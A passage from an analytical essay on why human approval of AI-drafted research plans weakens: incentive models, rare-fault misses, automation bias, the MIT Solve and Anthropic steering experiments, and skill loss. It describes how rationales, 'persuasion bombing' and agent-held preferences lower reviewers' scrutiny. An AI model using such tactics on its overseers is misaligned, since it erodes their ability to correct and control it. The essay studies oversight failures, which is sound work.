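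Aghion and Tirole add the shortage of time in extensions of the model. If one approver oversees several similar proposers, the same total effort is spread over all of them, so four proposers at e = 0.95 would get about 0.036 each instead of 0.145. They conclude that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, because people have more reason to look for good projects when their manager is too busy to overrule them. That benefit probably shrinks when the proposer is an AI system, which presumably searches as hard whether or not it expects a refusal, but the loss of control remains.

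Adding approvers can make things worse. If several people share the benefit of a good choice equally, each has a reason to leave the checking to the others. Under the same simple assumption about effort, a lone approver facing a proposer at e = 0.5 would learn the truth 55% of the time. Eight who split the benefit would each learn it about 5% of the time, and the chance that any of them did would be only 33%. Aghion and Tirole point out that the result depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If the first hour of reading takes almost no effort and the tenth is exhausting, eight people reading for an hour each do better than one person reading all day.

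Urgency also encourages approvers to sign without checking. Suppose the approver can start checking only once the proposal arrives, and each month of delay loses a month of the project's useful life. Ignoring discounting, the approver does best to sign at once whenever that life is shorter than α/((1 − α)h), where h is the monthly rate at which checking reveals the truth. If checking takes about two months on average and the approver puts α at 0.9, the limit is 18 months. A new model can overtake an AI research result within a year, so many AI research projects would fall under that limit.

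Unlike the approver in the model, real approvers learn a bit about a proposal instead of everything or nothing, and they seldom put a number on their trust. The prediction that checking falls as proposals improve still follows, as long as approvers weigh the effort of checking against what it is likely to change.

### What it costs to pay for vigilance

The approver in Aghion and Tirole's model keeps the whole benefit of a good choice, but an employee who reviews proposals gets hardly any of it. The employee can therefore lose the incentive to check long before checking stops being worthwhile for the organization.

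A serious reading takes six hours. If a faulty proposal wastes three months of one person's work, about 480 hours, and a serious reading raises the chance of catching the fault by 50 percentage points, then reading saves the organization time whenever more than 2.5% of proposals are faulty. For a year's agenda for ten people, about 19,000 hours, the threshold is roughly 0.06%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates a similar break-even for checking someone else's draft of a short financial brief. If each look-up takes three minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours, checking every line saves time only when the error rate is above 4.5%. An AI reviewer given these figures checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. So replacing human readers with AI ones makes more reading hours available, but a reviewer that has to economize on checks will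 still make fewer of them when faults are rare.

For the reviewer, though, checking means losing six hours of their own research. If they catch a fault, the project never runs, and nobody sees the waste they prevented. If they miss it, the project fails a year later, and the failure looks like bad luck.

The obvious remedy is to pay people for getting it right. Let c be the cost of checking to the reviewer, p the share of proposals that are faulty, and Δ the extra chance of catching a fault that checking brings. Checking makes a right decision more likely by pΔ, so a reviewer who earns a bonus for each right decision will check only if the bonus is at least:

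bonus = c/(pΔ)

If six hours of checking costs the reviewer $600 and Δ is 0.5, the bonus has to be $6,000 when 20% of proposals are faulty, $60,000 when 2% are, and $600,000 when 0.2% are. The organization pays it nearly every time, because almost all the decisions would have been right without checking.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, as reported in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Sensible managers may then hold back better tools, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. According to the article, requiring a human check without rethinking pay and accountability can create an illusion of control. *The Scaling Paradox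 in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related result by Lu and Tomlin that managers who receive an AI forecast may put less effort into their own forecasting.

More sophisticated pay contracts help less than one might hope. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who correct an AI assistant's answers when their employer can't see their effort. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to keep people trying grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The paper then considers any pay rule that depends only on whether the final answers were right, including random spot checks and comparisons between workers. The required payment still grows without limit as p falls, but the proven lower bound grows much more slowly, in line with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral worker. Cutting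 the error rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the first bound by ten and doubles the second. Planting tasks with known errors and paying workers for catching them avoids this growth.

A cheaper contract, which their theorem doesn't cover, would pay reviewers only when they catch a real fault. The bonus would be just as large, but the organization would pay it so rarely that the average cost would stay near $600 per proposal, however rare faults became. With 0.2% of proposals faulty, though, a reviewer would catch one fault in every thousand readings. A group that reads 13 proposals a month would wait more than six years for one catch, and few people would work for a reward that distant. The contract also gives reviewers a financial reason to find fault with sound proposals, and somebody has to certify that a rejected project would have failed.

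The strength of the paradox depends on p, which may not be small for research. When 200 proposals compete for money that can fund 13, most of them are not the best use of it, however competently the AI system wrote them. A reviewer who sees all 200 has many to reject and therefore good reason to read them carefully. The paradox applies fully when the reviewer sees one proposal at a time, after an earlier filter has removed the obvious failures, and only has to approve or reject it.

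Besides money, scientists care about the work and their reputations. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the theory. The theorists derived their results and didn't measure how salaried research leaders behave as the proposals they receive improve.

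### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even a motivated reviewer can miss a fault because faults are rare. Psychologists found this in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues as the first in visual cognition to explore the problem. As targets became rarer, observers became far more likely to miss them. Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking out for hazards, and have found it hard to reduce.

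The radiology evidence is the closest to professional review. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary workload than in the single session. Experts with serious responsibilities read the same images in both settings, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

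Having several people look doesn't always fix this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. They missed a larger share of the events as the events became rarer, and pooled judgments showed the same pattern. Pooling usually lowered the miss rate, but it didn't help in one set of trials where only 10% of items were positive and individuals missed more than half of the positives. This is because if each of five people misses a fault 60% of the time, a majority of the five misses it 68% of the time. A committee whose members all expect proposals to be sound could be in the same position.

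Whether any of this carries over to reading proposals depends on why it happens. Part of it is reasonable. When 20% of proposals are faulty, the odds against a fault are 4 to 1, and when 2% are, they are 49 to 1, so a careful reviewer should want about twelve times as much evidence before objecting. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer targets, and that they also give up searching sooner. The first change would make an approver more willing to sign good and bad proposals alike, and it should affect readers as much as searchers.

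Other explanations for missed targets would not all apply equally well to reviewing plans. Some laboratory misses seem to come from haste, since observers who get a chance to correct their last response catch many of their own mistakes. Someone who spends an afternoon on a plan already has that chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Attention also drifts during reading, especially after dozens of competent documents in a week.

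Cox also contrasts the effect with the opposite one, in which people widen a category as its members become rare and start to flag borderline cases. Feedback seems to partly determine which effect occurs. People who approve research get little feedback, and get it late, so their standards might loosen or tighten as bad proposals become rare.

The radiologists and most of the laboratory subjects were looking for something in an image. A flaw in a research plan may be something the plan leaves out, or may show only when the plan is compared with a project it doesn't mention, and a reader can discuss the plan with colleagues before deciding. The rare-target effect is probably a minor worry for a yearly agenda that a committee argues over for days. It is more serious for the hundreds of small approvals that follow, where a principal investigator clears one plausible next step after another and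 almost never finds anything wrong.

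## Deference to AI recommendations and explanations

A research proposal usually comes with a recommendation to go ahead and a page or two of reasons. Both can sway even an approver who has time to check and wants to get it right. Psychologists first studied this influence in aviation.

By the 1990s, airliners carried computers that planned routes, monitored the engines and diagnosed faults. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave false information. A pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system gave no warning, and a commission error by following the system when other instruments contradict it. The researchers called the tendency behind both errors automation bias.

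In a 1998 study by Mosier's group, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. In a later experiment with students, the same researchers reduced errors by holding participants accountable for their accuracy. Requiring a signature on a form may therefore do little unless the signer feels accountable for the result.

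Automation bias differs from complacency, which is failing to monitor a system. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people juggling several tasks missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. A laboratory head who stops opening an agent's weekly reports is complacent. One who reads a plan, notices that the pilot data don't fit it and signs because the system recommended it shows automation bias. Reminders to open the reports might fix the complacency but would not affect the bias.

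### Screening innovations at MIT Solve

The closest experiment to the approval of research agendas took place at MIT Solve, a program that connects social entrepreneurs with funding. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 submissions to Solve's 2024 health equity challenge and asked 228 people to decide which should go on to the next round. The screeners were 72 experts (Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 lay people, mostly business undergraduates.

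Solve rejects about half of its submissions at this stage, using five criteria. Its staff regard three as factual: whether a prototype exists, whether the submission answers the challenge, and whether it relies on technology. The other two are matters of opinion: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to send to an outside reviewer.

Lane and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 apply the same criteria, with examples from the previous year's decisions. It recommended passing 20 submissions and failing 28. Each screener then worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendation, the AI's verdict on each criterion, or those verdicts with written rationales of about 200 words. Everyone could read the full applications, and a timer allowed two and a half minutes for each. The 3,002 decisions came out as follows.

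| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Rejected when the AI objected on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Rejected when the AI objected on matters of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

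The AI's recommendation alone raised screeners' agreement with it by 19 percentage points. Adding a rationale raised agreement by only 2 more points overall and 5 where the AI recommended rejection, but by 12 where the AI's objection was a matter of opinion. The share of screeners who rejected those submissions rose from about a quarter without AI help to more than half with a rationale.

Rationales made no difference to factual objections, perhaps because a screener can look up whether a prototype exists. Among screeners who had rationales, those who clicked around the application more also overrode the AI more often on these points. They chose how much to click, so the checking may have caused their doubts or resulted from them.

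The AI shifted the decisions of experts and lay screeners by similar amounts, whether its objection was factual or a matter of opinion. The main exception was when the AI recommended passing a submission and explained why. In that case, the effect came from lay screeners.

### Wrong rejections, and three versions of the results

More agreement does no harm if the AI is right, so Lane and colleagues also compared the decisions with outside experts' ratings of the submissions. The experts rated some of the submissions that the AI had recommended failing as very good. For these, screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, according to Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a business school podcast. Screeners who also saw a rationale overrode it about 40% of the time, so wrong rejections of these submissions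 rose from about 20% to 60%. These are round numbers, and they cover only some of the 28 submissions that the AI recommended failing.

The experiment has appeared under two titles, with results that seem to conflict. The conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports the same number of people, submissions and decisions as the 2024 version. Both titles are also listed as working paper 25-001, the earlier by the D^3 Institute at Harvard and the later by ESSEC Knowledge. The 2024 version led with the finding that AI made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission, and the 2025 version led with the rise in agreement. The conference abstract gives that rise as "19%", while a 2025 Ethical Psychology blog post that reprints the working paper's abstract gives 19 percentage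 points. Percentage points must be the right unit, because a rise from 54% to 73% is an increase of about 35%.

The versions also differ on decision quality. In 2024, Lane and colleagues reported that screeners given AI recommendations alone chose better submissions than those who also saw rationales or those who had no AI. In 2025, they reported that both AI groups did better than unaided screeners, and that rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improve decisions and rationales do not. In all three versions, rationales made people follow the AI more without making their choices better than recommendations alone did. It remains unclear whether AI recommendations with rationales lead to better choices than no AI.

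Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to research agendas. Screeners had two and a half minutes, most of them were students, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. GPT-4 was also judging other people's proposals, whereas an AI system that drafts an agenda is recommending its own. When GPT-4 recommended passing a submission, adding a rationale did not raise agreement above the 88% reached with the recommendation alone, although unaided screeners agreed so often that there was little room for an effect. So the evidence that rationales lead people to reject good ideas is stronger than the evidence that they lead people to approve bad ones. But an agenda also leaves projects out, and someone approving a plan that includes a fluent argument for passing over an unusual project is in much the same position as the Solve screeners.

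### How a rationale can lower scrutiny

Suppose an agent recommends that a laboratory stop one line of experiments and double the budget of another, and the head of the laboratory was inclined to do the reverse. If the head sees only the recommendation, resolving the disagreement means going back to the results. They may support or contradict the agent, and they may reveal something that neither had considered.

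When an AI gives reasons for its proposed agenda, the research head reads them before looking for their own. If the reasons seem plausible, the head starts judging the explanation instead of the projects. The explanation may mislead even if every reason in it is accurate, because the head can't check facts that it leaves out. The head can also repeat the reasons to colleagues who ask for a justification, so there is less need to look for others.

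The mouse-click data from MIT Solve loosely fit this account. When the AI objected on a matter of opinion and gave no reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject the submission. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners were looking for the reasons a rationale would have given. In the 2025 version, they also found that screeners agreed with the AI more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria. But one model wrote all the rationales for a submission, so their consistency is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

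A rationale should make an approver more confident in a recommendation only to the extent that wrong recommendations come with worse rationales. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and produces a convincing rationale for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing rationale should then raise an approver's confidence only from 80% to 81%, so an approver who ends up nearly certain is overconfident. Language models can write fluently in support of almost any verdict, and Lane and colleagues point out that the text is a plausible justification rather than a record of how the model reached its answer.

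Before chatbots were common, researchers had already noticed that explanations were a weak safeguard against AI errors. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reviews experiments in which people given a wrong AI suggestion did worse on average than they would have done alone, even when the suggestion came with an explanation. The paper draws on dual-process theory, the view that people mostly rely on quick shortcuts and only sometimes reason deliberately. An explanation helps only if the reader thinks it through, and a reader who would do that might have caught the error without it.

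Arguing with the system may not help either. Researchers quoted by MIT Sloan describe "persuasion bombing", in which a language model answers a reviewer's challenge with increasingly forceful rhetoric until the reviewer accepts the output, sometimes from exhaustion. A grant applicant can also persist, but eventually has to stop and wait for the panel's decision.

### Analysts whose agent had a preference

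At MIT Solve, expert ratings gave a rough idea of which recommendations were wrong. Deference is harder to see when a decision has several defensible answers, as many decisions in a research agenda do. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and what to do next. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial.

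One experiment recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what an intervention has changed. They worked with Anthropic's coding agent on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice program had helped farms, then recommend expanding or ending it. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, in which either option was defensible. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick.

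The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favored, so the agreement can't be explained by the agent having better judgment or the analysts already sharing its view. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favored the other option than when it agreed with them.

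The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An approver who makes only the last decision may therefore be choosing among results that the agent's earlier preferences have already shaped. A laboratory head who signs a yearly plan after months of small, agent-guided choices could be in that position.

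When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Mosier's pilots had made a similar mistake when explaining their decisions, as they tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. So a well-argued note from an approver is weak evidence of independent thought, because the arguments may have come from the proposal.

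The trial involved a single task of about an hour, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were sound, so an analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting the agent's suggestion. The agent also improved the work, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site: 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI and 6% with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. The same report includes the researchers' warning that if many teams use one model with the same preferences, their agreement could look like a consensus. A funder that receives ten plans recommending the same method might reasonably take them for ten independent opinions when they effectively reflect one model's preference.

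### Where expertise helps

According to IT之家, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the analysts' deference. This fits the MIT Solve result and older evidence collected in Requarth's *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026). In one study, altered listing prices swayed real estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted the influence and most of the agents denied it. In another, the six most skilled of 50 mammography readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Requarth distinguishes between noticing that a suggestion is wrong, which experts can do, and noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has shifted. Nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether such shifts build up.

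Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied twenty professionals with varying data-science skills who used the same agent to complete a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less so they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output.

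The two results are compatible. Iqbal's participants could submit something invalid, so expertise could help them spot errors. In Anthropic's trial both options were sound, so knowing more statistics would not have told an analyst which to prefer. Research agendas contain both kinds of decision. An expert approver is well placed to catch a flawed control group but is less protected when the agent steers them toward one reasonable research question over another.

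### The extra work of saying no

People may also accept a recommendation because rejecting it takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked whether an AI system had extracted the right values. Some participants who flagged a value as wrong also had to type in the correct one. This requirement reduced the number of corrections, and people accepted more wrong values.

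Approving a research plan takes only a signature, while rejecting one means writing reasons, disappointing a colleague and often proposing other work for the staff and computers. Institutions that require reasons only for refusals make this imbalance worse.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on performance. This is discouraging because approvers who rely on a system's track record need to respond when that record changes. A bonus for high accuracy made no meaningful difference either, which adds to doubts that paying people makes them more vigilant.

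Participants' attitudes toward AI and automation were the strongest predictor of their performance. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey that some participants took a week earlier. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favored automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Their advantage might also shrink with a system that is almost never wrong, because habitual doubt would then produce more false alarms than correct detections.

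### Scientists who disagree with themselves

To measure how much a recommendation changes an approver's judgment, we need to know how much that judgment changes without one. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas twice, usually a few weeks apart. Each time, a researcher scored six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. The researchers did not know that the human-written idea would be the same in both rounds. They gave 7,938 ratings in total, covering overall quality and eight specific qualities such as originality and feasibility.

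The repeated idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance. This result therefore does not fully support the word "drift" in the title. The data do show that researchers scored inconsistently. The reliability of the overall score was about 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their scores exactly. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the person had really changed their mind. The weight researchers gave each quality changed little.

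The measurement error of a single score was about 1.6 points. Suppose a scientist approves any idea scoring 7 or more, and their scores for one idea would average 6 over many fresh readings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the idea passes about 26% of the time, and two readings lead to different decisions 39% of the time. An approver this unsure may have little basis for rejecting a confident recommendation, though being unsure is also a reason to listen to a good adviser. When someone changes their mind after reading an AI's rationale, part of the change may be noise from judging the idea a second time.

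Zhang and colleagues then adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new selection seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in how people scored the repeated idea. A laboratory that tunes its proposal system to past approvals could make the same mistake. Its approvers might accept more proposals because the system had learned their preferences, even if the proposals were no better.

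### When people trust AI too little

There is also plenty of evidence that people defer to AI too little. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people rejected correct advice in about 41% of their disagreements with the AI and accepted wrong advice in about 8%. These people did narrow tasks and had mostly committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas Anthropic's analysts worked with an agent that did much of the analysis and argued for its preferences throughout. Whether approvers should rank proposals before seeing the AI's view depends partly on how much this difference matters.

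Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the habit of preferring one's own judgment even when an algorithm performs better. *Overcoming aversion to AI based recommendation systems in innovation* raises the concern that it will lead innovation managers and members of the public who vote on ideas to ignore useful tools. Senior scientists have a further motive to reject AI recommendations, since visibly deferring to a machine may suggest that the laboratory doesn't need them. A scientist who rejects a good proposal for that reason hasn't judged it on its merits, any more than one who rubber-stamps a bad proposal.

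Transparency can also lead people to reject a model's advice. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research at a large fashion company whose staff were more likely to accept advice from an algorithm they couldn't interpret than from one they could. Someone who can see how a model works can also see what it ignores, and may overrule it for that reason, rightly or wrongly. Written rationales, like those in the MIT Solve study, don't expose the model's workings in this way, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

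Explanations can also change how often people override AI recommendations without making those overrides more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

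Explanations seem most useful when checking them is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher on the subject, says that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. Some parts of a research plan can meet that condition. An approver can spot a wrong budget estimate in a few minutes by comparing it with what the last three similar projects cost. The approver has no similarly quick way to check an argument that a question is important and timely, because that requires knowing the field well enough to have written the argument.

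## Loss of the understanding needed to judge

People mostly learn to judge research by doing it. An approver who has spent years running experiments knows which kinds of promising results tend to fail to replicate, and how long a project planned for six weeks usually takes. When AI systems run the experiments, the approver gets less of this practice. Judging the next proposal then takes longer and feels less certain, which gives the approver a reason to delegate more of the judging too, and so to get even less practice.

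The loop worsens the incentive problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a sensible approver checks less as the proposer improves. Suppose that losing touch with the work makes checking twice as hard. For the approver who trusts a very able proposer, the best level of checking effort roughly halves, from 0.145 to about 0.07. If the trust is deserved, the approver's expected payoff falls only from 0.866 to 0.860, so the approver would hardly notice the lost understanding. But if the proposer's preferences match the approver's only 30% of the time, the chance of going ten decisions without catching a wrong recommendation rises from 36% to 61%.

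### Bainbridge's control room

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first described this loop in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control. Computers were taking over process plants that people had run by hand. She argued that designers automated what they could and left operators with the rest, which meant watching the system and stepping in when it failed.

Automation made both jobs harder. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who only watch lose this skill through lack of practice, but they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

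Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge argued that this knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching can't replace it, because people don't understand or remember much of what they never apply. She worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Laboratories may now be in that position, because today's approvers mostly trained before agents could run experiments. A laboratory could therefore delegate heavily for years before the loss of skill showed in its decisions.

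Bainbridge also thought that the monitor had "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it and can only ask whether its decisions seem acceptable. Making operators keep a log didn't solve inattention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A form that asks approvers to confirm that they reviewed a plan has the same weakness.

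Her paper is mostly argument, supported by other people's studies of operators. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Loss of skill should be less dangerous in approving research than in running a plant, because approvers have days or weeks to decide and don't have to take over within minutes. But a plant has a known correct state and alarms that sound when it leaves that state, and a research agenda has neither.

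### An experiment with programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less from a task when they do it with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half to work with a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Both groups had instructions and web search.

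Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could and paid each a flat $150. Participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, all of which a person needs to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because people can easily look up syntax.

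The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%. Anthropic's summary of the study lists averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference. The largest gap was in finding errors. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them without AI.

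Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Some errors, such as a function that never ran because the program hadn't waited for it, forced people to work out how Trio behaves. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

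The averages also hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
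| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people with no AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions, and groups of two or four people are too small to prove much. Still, people in the first and fourth rows all let the assistant write the code, and differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it. An approver reading an AI-drafted plan can also either try to understand it or approve it without doing so.

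Shen and Tamkin's study lasted about an hour and measured whether people gained new understanding, so it doesn't show that experts lose what they already know. It is most relevant to an approver who has to learn a new field from the proposals. They expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because agents leave people even less to do.

Other research suggests that the effect extends beyond programming but isn't inevitable. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, then without help again. Those who had asked for AI did worse in the last stage. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for people on the rosters of two elite competitions.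 According to the paper, this is because the competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly find people perform better while using AI, but their ability afterwards is flat or reduced, depending on how they interact with it. It adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies can see how much work their staff do with AI far more easily than they can see what their staff are learning. Bodkin and colleagues similarly complain that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish on automated research measures whether staff understand the work.

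### What people inside AI laboratories report

The evidence from the laboratories consists of personal accounts. The Anthropic employee who had "no idea what I've been up to anymore" when everything broke also told Anthropic that, on days when everything works, they feel nothing they do matters because automation does it all better and faster. The employee notices the missing understanding only when something fails, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

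Daniel Selsam, who has worked on AI for over fifteen years and at OpenAI for almost five, wrote in his 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote more of the passage, in which Selsam describes researchers depending on models "even to perceive the world" and admits that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. Roon says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

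In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Some feared a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One engineer explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that turns out not to matter for the problem, but that helps them build a picture of the whole system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't get that picture.

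Another engineer compared growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, with little thought about alternatives. Their colleagues disagreed about whether this matters. One thought AI had sped up their learning, and another was sure their skills were fading but could come back if needed. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

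None of these accounts measures anyone's understanding or shows that anyone approved something they should have refused. Anthropic's respondents weren't anonymous to their employer, and they were using models that are now more than a year old. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. Selsam was arguing that AI poses grave risks, and examples of lost control support that case. But the accounts agree, and they come from people who have little to gain by admitting that they don't understand their own work.

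### Too little time or too little understanding

An approver may fail to understand a proposal because they lack the time to follow it. In a more serious case, no available person could follow the proposal however long they had. Researchers on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, have long anticipated the second case. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond experts' understanding.

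Almost all present evidence is about a shortage of time. Reviewers of open-source code wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew, but nothing in those figures suggests the code had become too hard for them. Shen and Tamkin's programmers could learn Trio in half an hour when they had to. It is unclear from Roon's remark whether staff stopped reading the code because there was too much of it or because it was too difficult.

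The second gap already exists in one area. Nobody can fully explain why large AI models behave as they do, and the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose don't require staff to do so. But this ignorance predates AI-written proposals, and researchers have worked around it by testing models instead of explaining them. An agenda would fall fully into the second gap if nobody in the laboratory could understand its reasons for preferring one project to another. Approvers would then also face Bainbridge's impossible task.

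A laboratory could test whether reviewers lack time or understanding by giving them more time with the same proposals. If they then catch more flaws, they were short of time. If they don't, either they lack the understanding to find more or there are no more to find.

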